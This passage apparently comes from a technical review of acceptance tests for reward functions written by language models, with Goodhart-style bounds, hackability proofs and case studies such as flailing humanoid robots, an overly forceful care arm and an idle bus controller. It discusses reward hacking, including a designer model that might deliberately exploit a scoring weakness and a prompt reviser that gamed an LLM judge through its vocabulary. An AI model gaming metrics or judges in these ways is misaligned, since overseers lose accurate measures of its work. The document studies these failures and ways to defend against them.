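If each round may lower the metric by up to d, these drops can add up over the rounds. The metric's error, at most e per score, counts only for the first and last reward functions, because every comparison in between uses the metric alone. When each candidate is compared with the best score so far, the true objective can fall by at most d + 2e from its starting value, however long the search runs.

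On the single bus line, the 10% tolerance alone lets one revision lose about half of the best controller's 264-second gain. If the error e is 65 seconds, an accepted revision could lose the whole gain. An error that large is plausible. If the average left out 12% of passengers because they never got off, and their trips took nine minutes longer than everyone else's, it would be off by 65 seconds.

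### Why e can be large for the policies that training finds

A designer usually checks a metric against familiar behaviour, where it may work well. But the bound holds only if e covers every policy the search might reach, including unfamiliar ones.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed is associated with shorter commuting time. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind the blockage stood still. The true score fell from −2,280 under the ordinary driving policy to −57,380.

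Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases a proxy reward differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so a constant bound on the error is useless. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for reward functions learned from data. A function can be accurate on the data and still lead to a poor policy, because training takes the agent into situations that the data didn't cover.

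Restricting the search to small changes protects only partially, since a serious error may lie close to the starting policy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, constructs a small example in which the policies closer to the starting policy have the larger gap between score and true value.

### Selection inflates scores

Suppose the metric equals the objective plus an error that is independent of it, and that both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true value of a policy with a known score. Measured from the average policy, it is:

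real gain = apparent gain × Var(objective) / (Var(objective) + Var(error))

If the objective and the error have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is error. Eureka, for example, picks the best of 16 candidates in each round. If the objective and the error each have a standard deviation of 1, the winner will score about 2.5 above average on the metric but only about 1.25 above average on the objective.

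This is another form of the winner's curse, and retesting on fresh seeds doesn't correct it because the error comes from the policy itself. A controller that scores well because it strands passengers will also score well on thirty other mornings.

In this simple model, choosing the higher score is still the right decision, but the size of the gain is exaggerated. Real results can be worse. Gao and colleagues trained language models against a learned reward model, with a larger model standing in for human judges. The true score rose and then fell while the training score kept rising. They point out that independent normal errors can't produce such a fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

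One candidate is dependence between the error and the objective. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If a is the variance of the objective, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the real share of a gain becomes:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With equal variances the share is still one half, whatever the covariance. But if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, so that errors are large and tend to favour bad policies, the share is −0.25. Each extra point on the metric then goes with an expected loss of a quarter of a point on the objective. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove their result for cases where the objective varies more than the error, but the formula holds for any jointly normal pair. A designer who could measure both the metric and the objective would probably notice the problem, because the two would be negatively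 correlated from the start.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The shape of the error's distribution matters as well as the error's size. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows, which makes extreme errors far more common than under a normal distribution.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a rule much like an acceptance test, which keeps anything whose score reaches a threshold. It assumes that the score is the true value plus an independent error, and examines how the average true value of the accepted cases changes as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, this average grows without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a much lighter one, a very high score is almost always due to a large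 error. The average then falls back to that of all cases, so passing a very demanding test is no evidence of quality.

Even if the error has light tails, raising the threshold may not keep raising the average true value of accepted cases when the error depends on the objective. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the objective is a standard normal variable and the metric is exact, except when the objective is between −1 and 1, where the metric has a normal error with variance 4. A score of 6 or more is then over a million times more likely to come from a case in that range with a large positive error than from a case whose true value is at least 6. They say the average true value of accepted cases tends to 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, but either way the average stops growing.

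Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors come with low true values, and raising the metric drives the true objective towards its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the weak form, further optimisation is useless but not harmful.

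It isn't clear which case applies to reward design. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, but nobody seems to have measured traffic or robot metrics this way. A success rate can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it lies between 0 and 1. Its error e on a policy can still reach 1, and then the d + 2e bound guarantees nothing.

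These results also concern ever higher thresholds. An acceptance test with a generous tolerance sets its threshold below the last accepted score, so each comparison selects only weakly. The pressure is stronger when a system picks the best of many candidates. A numerical example of Wahi's shows how few may be needed. It has five possible outputs, and the metric rates the two rarest ones highest although their true value is low. Together they make up 4% of all draws. From Wahi's figures one can calculate what happens when a system draws several candidates and keeps the one with the best score:

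| Candidates drawn | Average metric score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Eureka tries up to 80 candidates per search and 400 per task. The table shows that a flaw too rare to notice in a handful of candidates can determine the winner of a normal-sized search. It isn't a forecast, because Eureka's candidates are not independent draws and real metrics may be much better than the one used here.

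### Hackability, applied to a metric

The definition of hackability by Skalse and colleagues concerns two reward functions, but it carries over to a metric F and an objective G. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with:

F(π) < F(π′) and G(π) > G(π′)

A test with zero tolerance accepts a change for the worse when the revised policy π′ scores higher than the current policy π on the metric but lower on the true objective. A positive tolerance also accepts changes that lower both scores, as long as the metric falls by no more than the tolerance.

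Skalse and colleagues proved that F and G are hackable over the set of all policies unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The proof is short if agents may toss a coin at the start of a run. Suppose F and G are not hackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both scores and some policy is worst on both. An agent can choose between these two with a weighted coin. As the weight shifts towards the best policy, both scores rise steadily from worst to best. Any other policy has the same F score as the coin at one weight, and the same G score as the coin at one weight. If the two weights differ, a coin weighted halfway between them beats that policy on one score and loses to it on the other, so F and G would be hackable. The two weights must be equal for every policy, so F and G rank all policies the same way.

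This argument applies to any scores that are averages over whole runs, including a success rate. Skalse and colleagues need a harder proof for policies that react only to the current state, and that proof assumes that both scores add up rewards step by step. The theorem still holds if the agent considers only near-optimal policies, so training well does not avoid the problem.

A search with an acceptance test compares only a finite number of policies, perhaps a dozen. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove the more encouraging result that there is always a metric that ranks the policies differently from the objective but never puts two of them in the opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from that result, which excludes some degenerate sets. But the designer has to choose the metric before knowing which policies the search will produce.

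Their cleaning robot example shows that a small change in what the owner values can make a metric misrank outcomes. Suppose the metric counts clean rooms, while the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2. Any two rooms are worth more than any single one, so the count never reverses the owner's ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the count ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

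Hackability is a strict standard because a trivial reversal counts as much as a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals above some size. The bound e does roughly this, because if one policy scores higher on the metric, the other can score higher on the objective by at most 2e.

### Metrics that correlate with the objective

Recent work by Laidlaw and colleagues replaces the constant e with a correlation, which a designer might be able to estimate. They call a stand-in reward *r-correlated* if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the stand-in does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. These definitions set a clear threshold for failure and allow the stand-in to be very wrong about states and actions the reference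 policy never visits.

In an acceptance test, the natural reference policy is the last accepted one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case over all true rewards that have the assumed correlation. Let m be the change in the metric from the old policy to the new one, in standard deviations measured under the old policy. In the same kind of units:

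change in objective ≥ r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how much the two policies differ in the time they spend across states and actions. The formula applies to metrics that sum a score from each step.

If the metric has a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective and the χ² divergence between the new and old policies is 1, the objective may have fallen by up to 0.6 standard deviations even when the metric doesn't change. If the metric falls by 0.1, which a tolerance might allow, the objective may have fallen by up to 0.68. Only a rise of more than 0.6 in the metric guarantees that the objective improved. If the new policy behaves very differently and χ² is 25, the metric has to rise by more than 3. If the new policy does anything that the old one never did, no rise in the metric guarantees an improvement.

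The second term takes the place of 2e in the simpler bound, and it grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. This is a problem for systems that retrain from scratch on each revised reward function, as the bus system does, because nothing keeps the new policy close to the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues add a penalty during training for moving away from the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, this penalty improved the result from −57,380 to −1,150, better than the reference policy's −2,280. Liu, Sun and Zheng train agents against the worst-case reward and report better worst-case results in five environments.

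*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that an optimal policy for its repaired reward function does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. All these guarantees compare the new policy with a reference, so a policy can meet them and still do badly on the true reward if the reference does badly.

### Four routes to a misleading pass

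*The reward function copies the metric's flaw.* The designer model's input usually identifies the metric, and the obvious way to raise the score is to reward the quantity the metric measures. If average speed were both the metric and the main term of the reward function, the cars on the on-ramps would earn a high reward and pass the test. Training normally optimizes the reward function, and the metric is used only to choose among finished policies. If the reward function contains the metric, training optimizes the metric too.

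*The designer model fits the metric through repeated feedback.* Human experts do this too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that researchers behind eight publications described their reward design when contacted, and all had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts design rewards under controlled conditions and found that the experts overfitted them. Separate computational experiments in the paper confirmed that a reward function can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so it may fail when either changes.

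Wahi describes a system in which one language model revised prompts and another judged the results. One revision raised the pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change. Wahi also warns that limiting the size of each edit doesn't limit the total change, since many small accepted edits can add up to a large one.

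*The metric omits a cost.* In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, an agent sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and the stand-in reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The agent trained on that reward got a true score of −29.6, down from −12.3 under the reference policy. An omitted cost can also grow without the agent exploiting the omission, because neither the reward nor the metric limits it. For example, a revised reward function that makes a robot's joints wear out faster can still pass if nobody measures wear.

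*Test conditions differ from use.* Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, observe that designers write a reward with certain scenarios in mind, and it may lead to bad behaviour in new ones, such as unfamiliar terrain. Testing only on hard cases doesn't solve this. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, which a standard difficulty measure had rated as easy. The agent may also have learned the wrong goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a deployed agent pursues a goal at odds with the one it was trained on.

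A faulty simulator can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the metric is right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of Skalse and colleagues' theorem for this case and calculates how accurate a simulator must be to rule out large reversals. Suppose the metric adds up scores between 0 and 1 with a discount factor of 0.95, the one used for the buses, so the highest possible total is 20. To guarantee that no policy beats another by more than 1 point in the simulator but loses to it by more than 1 point in reality, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next must be within about 0.3 percentage points of the truth, in every state and for every action. This is a worst case, and a much cruder simulator may rank the policies in an actual search correctly.

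None of the four routes requires intent. A search that keeps high-scoring candidates will keep errors that produce high scores, and as Wahi notes, the optimiser doesn't have to understand the flaw. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, similarly argues that qualities an evaluation leaves out can suffer "without assuming a malicious agent". Intent could still make things worse, because a capable designer model might recognise a weakness in the scoring code and write a reward function to exploit it. The score would look the same if the model had found the weakness by accident.

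### What an independent metric still catches

The evidence suggests, however, that most bad reward functions fail in much cruder ways, which even an imperfect metric can expose. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions written by Eureka and another system, URDP, for 20 dexterous manipulation tasks. Among Eureka's functions, 21.2% gave the agent no useful signal, and a further 10.4% gave it a high reward even though it failed the task. For URDP, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%.

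Both kinds of failure show up in the success rate, so simply checking it would have caught nearly a third of Eureka's reward functions. Because the study used the success rate to define failure, it couldn't count reward functions that led to success by unacceptable means.

A metric that differs from the true objective can still filter out most bad revisions if its errors are unrelated to the reward function's. Suppose 30 of every 100 revisions are bad, and the metric rejects 90% of them and accepts all the good ones. Then only 3 of the 73 accepted revisions are bad, or about 4%. Now suppose half of the bad revisions share a flaw with the metric and always pass. Between 16 and 17 bad revisions are then accepted, about 19% of the total accepted, even though the metric still rejects 90% of the other bad revisions.

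To keep the errors separate, developers can compute the metric from different quantities than the reward function uses, test under conditions close to real use, and limit what the designer model learns about the scoring. Changing only the seeds or the test cases separates the errors less. Wahi points out that new cases scored by the same judge can show that a system has memorised the old ones, but not that it has learned to exploit the judge.

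The metric is also hard to keep independent during a search, because its score guides the designer model's next revision. A metric that is a good check on the first few reward functions may therefore be a much poorer check on the fiftieth.

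## Accepted rewards that produced bad behaviour

Few studies have measured how often agents with good scores behave badly, because this requires someone to watch the trained agents or measure something the search did not use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, is the most systematic attempt. It compares six reward-design methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, using a common framework called BIRD. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function, and nearly every search trained 40 policies.

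REvolve, which evolves several populations of reward functions side by side, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. Two new methods, which add a few simple design choices to an existing one, ranked above all six earlier methods.

These rankings depend on the benchmarks' scores. For example, selecting candidates by task success was one of the four design choices that clearly helped, but task success was also the final score on six of the nine tasks used to test that choice, so the result follows partly from how the tasks were scored. To find out whether higher scores meant better behaviour, two of the paper's authors watched video of the trained robots.

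### High scores without walking

The two raters judged 257 clips, each showing one episode. They scored each clip on five-point scales for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). They did not know which method had produced a clip.

The clearest failures came from HumanoidBench, where a simulated human-shaped robot has to walk or crawl. The benchmark's own reward combines posture, forward speed close to one metre per second and low motor effort. In the comparison, the methods that chose between reward functions by numerical score used the total of this reward as the score.

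Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies in the sample scored above 75%, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The paper describes high-scoring robots that flailed frantically in both tasks. An acceptance test on this score would have accepted any of the nine over any lower-scoring policy on the same task, whatever the tolerance.

Such a test would rarely have replaced a good gait with a bad one, because there were hardly any good gaits. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on this benchmark, 70 were the lowest possible score. The search would instead have recorded progress towards walking while the robots kept flailing.

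Reinforcement learning sometimes finds odd solutions, so the bad behaviour could have come from the training instead of the score. To check, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the score evidently does not distinguish walking from hopping.

For these tasks, the study's final comparison uses a different score, based on average forward speed. The robot that rocks in place would presumably score poorly, but one that hops forward at the right speed could still score well.

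On a scale from 0 to 1, the HumanoidBench clips averaged 0.33 on the benchmark's reward and only 0.10 on human ratings of completion, so the raters mostly thought that the robots were not walking or crawling at all. This is a more serious failure than an ugly gait, which might not matter to someone who only needs a robot to cross a room.

### Good scores with rough handling

Assistax is a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a robot arm helps a patient, such as feeding them or scratching an itch. One scratching policy scored at least 75% on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that this is enough to cause severe pain.

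An acceptance test that required 75% of the reward would have passed this policy. The reward includes terms for contact force, but it adds them to the other terms over an episode of 1,000 steps, so a brief violent push may barely affect the total. The policy did poorly on Assistax's separate reward for what the patient would prefer.

This is a single example, and the paper doesn't report how long the force lasted or how many other policies pressed as hard. Simulated contacts can also produce brief force spikes that would not occur with a real arm. Even so, anyone building a care robot would want to know about a reading like this, and the score did not reflect it.

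A student course project found a similar pattern on two simulated robot-arm tasks. GPT-4o wrote a reward function for each task and then refined it as Eureka does. The students measured the success rate and the share of steps with a "jerk violation", a change in the arm's command from one step to the next that exceeds a set amount.

On a task where the arm slides an object to a target, refinement raised success from 14% to 64%, but jerk violations also rose from 8.8% to 14.3%. On a task where the arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, refinement improved both measures. Adding a small penalty for straying from a reference policy then raised success from 52% to 93%, but it also raised jerk violations from 24.4% to 57.5%. An acceptance test on success rate would have passed both the refinement and the penalty, even if it tolerated no drop in success.

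Refinement reduced another measure of roughness, the share of steps with a very large command, on both tasks, including sliding, where the refined policy was rougher by the other measure. The project does not report how results varied between training seeds, and it measured commands to the arm instead of actual forces. Its results show that success and smoothness can move in opposite directions, but they are too limited to show how often this happens.

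### How closely scores follow human ratings

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also measured the rank correlation between benchmark scores and human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the clips fall in the same order on both measures, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Scores and ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table gives 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

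| Benchmark | Clips | Mean score | Mean human completion rating | Correlation with completion | Correlation with naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot-arm tasks) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.71 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated robots) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | Not rated |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | Ratings too uniform |
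| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.76) | 0.47 (0.17 to 0.70) |

An acceptance test compares two policies at a time, so these correlations are easier to interpret as rates of agreement on pairs. If scores and ratings were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.78 would mean that the higher-scoring of two clips also received the higher rating about 79% of the time. For Assistax, with a correlation of 0.36, the figure would be about 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These are rough estimates, because the correlations pool several tasks and a search compares policies on only one.

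The score can be right even when the correlation is low. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did because they saw an arm in a plausible position and often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target, so the benchmark may well have been right. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark gave higher scores than the raters did, and the scripted hopping supports the raters' judgement. The two errors almost cancel in the overall averages of 0.47 and 0.46, which would look reassuring on their own.

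The HumanoidBench correlation is also low partly because human raters gave nearly every clip a very low rating, and no score can correlate strongly with ratings that barely vary.

Naturalness is harder to judge than completion. On the clips that both raters saw, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The benchmark's correlation with naturalness ratings over all clips was 0.47, almost as high as the correlation between the raters. The improvement a better metric could bring is therefore limited unless people first agree on what natural movement looks like.

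The study is limited as evidence about people in general because both raters co-wrote the paper, knew its purpose and were more familiar with the tasks than most people. They overlapped on only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, so most of the ratings come from one person. These limits matter most for the robot-arm tasks, where the raters were often unsure about naturalness, and much less for HumanoidBench, where they were highly confident in every naturalness rating and few people would call hopping backwards walking.

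Methods that never used the benchmark's score also failed to catch the bad behaviour. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues argue that rewards refined on success rates often produce policies that reach the goal but follow the instructions poorly. Their system, the Reward Design Agent, instead uses a model that can interpret images to judge the trained agent. In the BIRD comparison, this method gave less consistent results on Assistax and HumanoidBench, perhaps because contact forces and speeds are hard to see.

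Claude Opus 5, used as a judge of this kind, was least accurate on high-scoring clips, where its completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Most candidates late in a search are high-scoring, so the judge would be least reliable when it has to detect the smallest differences. Some of its errors came from camera angles that hid the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when people looked at the clips.

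### A bus controller that did nothing

In the bus system, an acceptance test did run, but a bad controller passed it. Yu and colleagues' search with Gemini 1.0 Pro ended with a controller that never held a bus. Such a controller produces the same simulation as no controller, so its average of 1,659 seconds must also be the no-holding result for that test seed.

The buses set off 320 seconds apart and then bunched badly. The gaps between them had a standard deviation of 473 seconds, compared with 72 seconds under the controller from the GPT-4 search.

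The controller's score of 1,659 seconds was poor, so the metric was not at fault. The controller passed because the previous accepted version, used as the reference, was poor too. With a 10% tolerance, that version must have averaged at least 1,508 seconds. The experts' handwritten dense reward led to 1,444 seconds on the same seed, so the search was still doing worse than the experts after nine rounds.

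Even comparing the controller with a fixed baseline might not have revealed the problem. A rule that rejects only controllers that score worse than no holding would have accepted this one, because its score exactly equalled the baseline. The rule has to require an improvement over the baseline to exclude a controller that does nothing.

Reward functions written by people can have the same result. Yu and colleagues also trained agents on the two Beijing lines using the experts' dense reward with a penalty for holding. The agents almost never held a bus, with average holding times of 0 and 0.01 seconds, and average travel time was the same as with no control.

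### What average travel time leaves out

The designed reward that did best on the Beijing lines beat the feedback rule on travel time but did worse on waiting time and service regularity.

| Measure (seconds) | Designed reward | Feedback rule | No holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 1,443 | 1,465 | 1,490 |
| Average waiting time | 159 | 153 | 185 |
| Standard deviation of gaps, Line 1 | 101 | 58 | 217 |
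| Standard deviation of gaps, Line 52 | 86 | 52 | 202 |
| Average holding time, Line 1 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Average holding time, Line 52 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 0 |

The gaps between buses varied about 70% more than under the feedback rule, and some buses still bunched. The designer model's prompt included balancing the gaps as well as shortening travel times, but the acceptance test checks only travel time. It would therefore have accepted a switch from the feedback rule to this controller as an improvement, despite the less regular gaps.

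Whether this is bad behaviour depends on how passengers value their time. Travel time includes waiting, so the average passenger spent 6 seconds more at the stop but about 27 seconds less on the bus. Transport planners often treat a minute of waiting as worse than a minute on board, but a minute of waiting would have to count as much as 4.6 minutes on board before the feedback rule was better for the average passenger. The trade therefore looks reasonable on average, although uneven gaps between buses also cause some very long waits and some crowding.

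An overall average can also improve while some passengers become worse off. When Yu and colleagues used the same trained agents on six Beijing lines, the average trip took 901 seconds, compared with 915 seconds under no control. But the average rose from 580 to 591 seconds on Line 38 and from 529 to 535 on Line 55. The controller would still have passed a test based on the overall average.

### The passengers who never arrived

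The largest gap in the bus metric concerns passengers on the two Beijing lines who were still travelling when the simulation ended. They made up 12.03% of passengers with no holding and 1.07% under the designed reward. Some passengers will not finish their trips under any controller because they set out late. But both controllers faced the same pattern of demand, so most of the 11-point difference must come from how the buses ran.

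Yu and colleagues' formula adds up the travel times of all passengers, but the paper doesn't explain how the formula treats passengers who never get off. The simplest possibility is that the formula leaves them out.

Suppose that it does. Let u be the share of passengers who don't finish, and let D be how much longer their trips would have taken than everyone else's. Then:

true average = reported average + u × D

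D is probably positive, because long trips are more likely than short ones to be unfinished when the simulation stops. The table shows how the comparison changes if D is the same for both controllers.

| Extra length of unfinished trips (D) | True average, designed reward (s) | True average, no holding (s) | Increase with no holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1,443 | 1,490 | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 1,450 | 1,562 | 8% |
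| 15 minutes | 1,453 | 1,598 | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 1,462 | 1,706 | 17% |

This bias does not weaken the paper's main result. If the calculation leaves out these passengers, the published figures make operating without holding look better than it was, and so understate the benefit of the designed reward.

The same bias could let a bad revision pass an acceptance test. Suppose the designed reward is the last accepted version, and a revision leads to a controller that never holds a bus. The controller's reported score is only 3% worse, so the revision passes easily. But if the unfinished trips are more than about 15 minutes longer than the others, the true loss is over 10%, and the revision would have failed if the score had been calculated correctly.

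A controller could even improve its score by delaying some passengers until after the simulation ends, because the average leaves out unfinished trips. The published results contain no evidence that a trained agent did this. To prevent it, the simulation could run until everyone has arrived. Counting each unfinished trip up to the end of the simulation would be easier but would still leave out any later delay.

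### Earlier mistakes by human designers

People made similar mistakes before language models did much of the reward design. In a 2023 study, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a very simple task. Each person had an hour. In the task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gets thirsty at random and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

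The reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of participants submitted one that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least some layouts the best policy for that reward was not the best for the metric.

One participant gave the agent 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and subtracted points in the other two states. Each number looks sensible as a rating of its state, but the agent earns the most in total by staying at the water and drinking forever, because it gets a steady 0.3 per step and avoids the risk of becoming thirsty on the way to the food.

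Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants rated states in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Claude Haiku made the same mistake when it rewarded an agent on every step for holding a key.

An acceptance test would catch the agent that only drinks, because it never eats and so scores zero. Other faults appeared only in some layouts. Of the 30 submitted functions, 25 had the correct optimal policy when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. A test that used only neighbouring corners could have accepted all 25, even though at least 11 of them would have failed with opposite corners.

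A good result can also depend on the training algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The two rankings of the functions had a correlation of only 0.07. For 107 functions that participants wrote, the correlations between pairs of training algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Noise in the scores also lowers these correlations, so they probably exaggerate how much the best reward function depends on the algorithm.

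The most extreme difference between algorithms shrank by nearly half in a second test, but it was still large. In the first test, agents trained on one reward function with a form of deep Q-learning spent an average of about 232,000 of a possible million steps fed, while agents trained on it with another algorithm averaged 107. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. A smaller gap was to be expected, because the example had been chosen for being extreme.

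The participants often settled on a reward function that was worse than one they had already tried. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier function did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms, and 15 of the 22 participants met this criterion. The criterion is lenient because the average participant tried about four functions, so an earlier one could win by luck in any of around nine comparisons.

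However, some differences were too large to dismiss. One participant tried a function that kept agents fed for about 138,000 steps with one of the standard algorithms, then submitted a different function that kept them fed for only about 1,000. A reward function that passes with one training algorithm therefore needs retesting before use with another.

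## Tests that check more than one score

An acceptance test can include extra checks, such as a limit on contact force. That limit would have rejected the robot arm that pressed on a patient with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, however well it scored on everything else. Some checks examine the reward function before any agent trains on it, and others examine the trained agent's behavior.

### Does the reward rank success above failure?

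*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CARD, which includes a check that needs no training. CARD keeps recorded runs from earlier agents, each marked as a success or a failure. When GPT-4 revises the reward function, CARD calculates what each run would have earned under the new code. Successful runs should earn more than failed ones.

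CARD divides each run's discounted total reward by the number of steps, because an episode usually ends once the robot succeeds, and a failed run could otherwise earn more by lasting longer. In the strict form of the test, the worst successful run must score higher than the best failed one. In practice, CARD accepts a revision if it ranks successful runs above failed ones more than 80% of the time. If a revision fails the test, CARD skips training and asks GPT-4 for another, giving it the percentage of correct rankings and the details of two runs.

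In one search, a robot arm had to unlock a door, and GPT-4's first revision of the reward function made no difference. After the ranking check failed, GPT-4 added a bonus of 10 for finishing the task, and the success rate rose sharply.

CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, and did at least as well on all 12 robot tasks. Most of the token saving comes from writing three reward functions instead of 96. CARD makes two revisions per search, so the ranking check runs only once before the final version and can save about one training run.

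Dividing by the number of steps can also hide a fault. Suppose a reward function gives 0.02 for each step forward and 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that walks to the goal in 20 steps receives a discounted total of 1.19, but one that walks in circles for 300 steps receives 1.90, so training favours circling. Divided by the number of steps, the reward averages 0.060 for finishing and only 0.006 for circling. The reward function therefore passes the test, although it has the reward-flooding fault that Wang and colleagues found most often.

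The check needs examples of both success and failure, so it can't start until some agent has succeeded. It also inherits any flaw in the definition of success. For example, if the definition only requires a package to be delivered, a robot that delivers it by throwing it counts as successful. A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee a good agent. On two tasks, performance fell considerably after a third revision, which Sun and colleagues attribute to unwanted changes in a reward function that already worked.

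### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

A person can tell a careful success from a reckless one. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, proposed by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how closely a reward function's ranking of example behaviour agrees with a person's. The reward function ranks the examples by their discounted totals, and the coefficient is:

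(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a driving task:

| Behaviour | Average return | Rank by reward | Rank by person |
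|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives safely 90% of the time, crashes 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four behaviours form six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree only on parking and risky driving, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A harsher crash penalty would repair the reward function. The risky driver's return is 0.9 × 10 plus 0.1 times the crash penalty, so any penalty below −90 would rank parking higher and raise the coefficient to 1.

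In a user study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water task, on which many human designers had made mistakes. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked the better one 93% of the time and rated the work as much less demanding. They also took about half as long on average, but that difference was not statistically significant and leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the examples.

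This study got its ranking from the task's own metric instead of an expert, and used the same metric to judge which reward function was better. It therefore couldn't test whether the coefficient detects problems that the metric misses.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated spacecraft landing, and 11 practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match those preferences. Six of the practitioners saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

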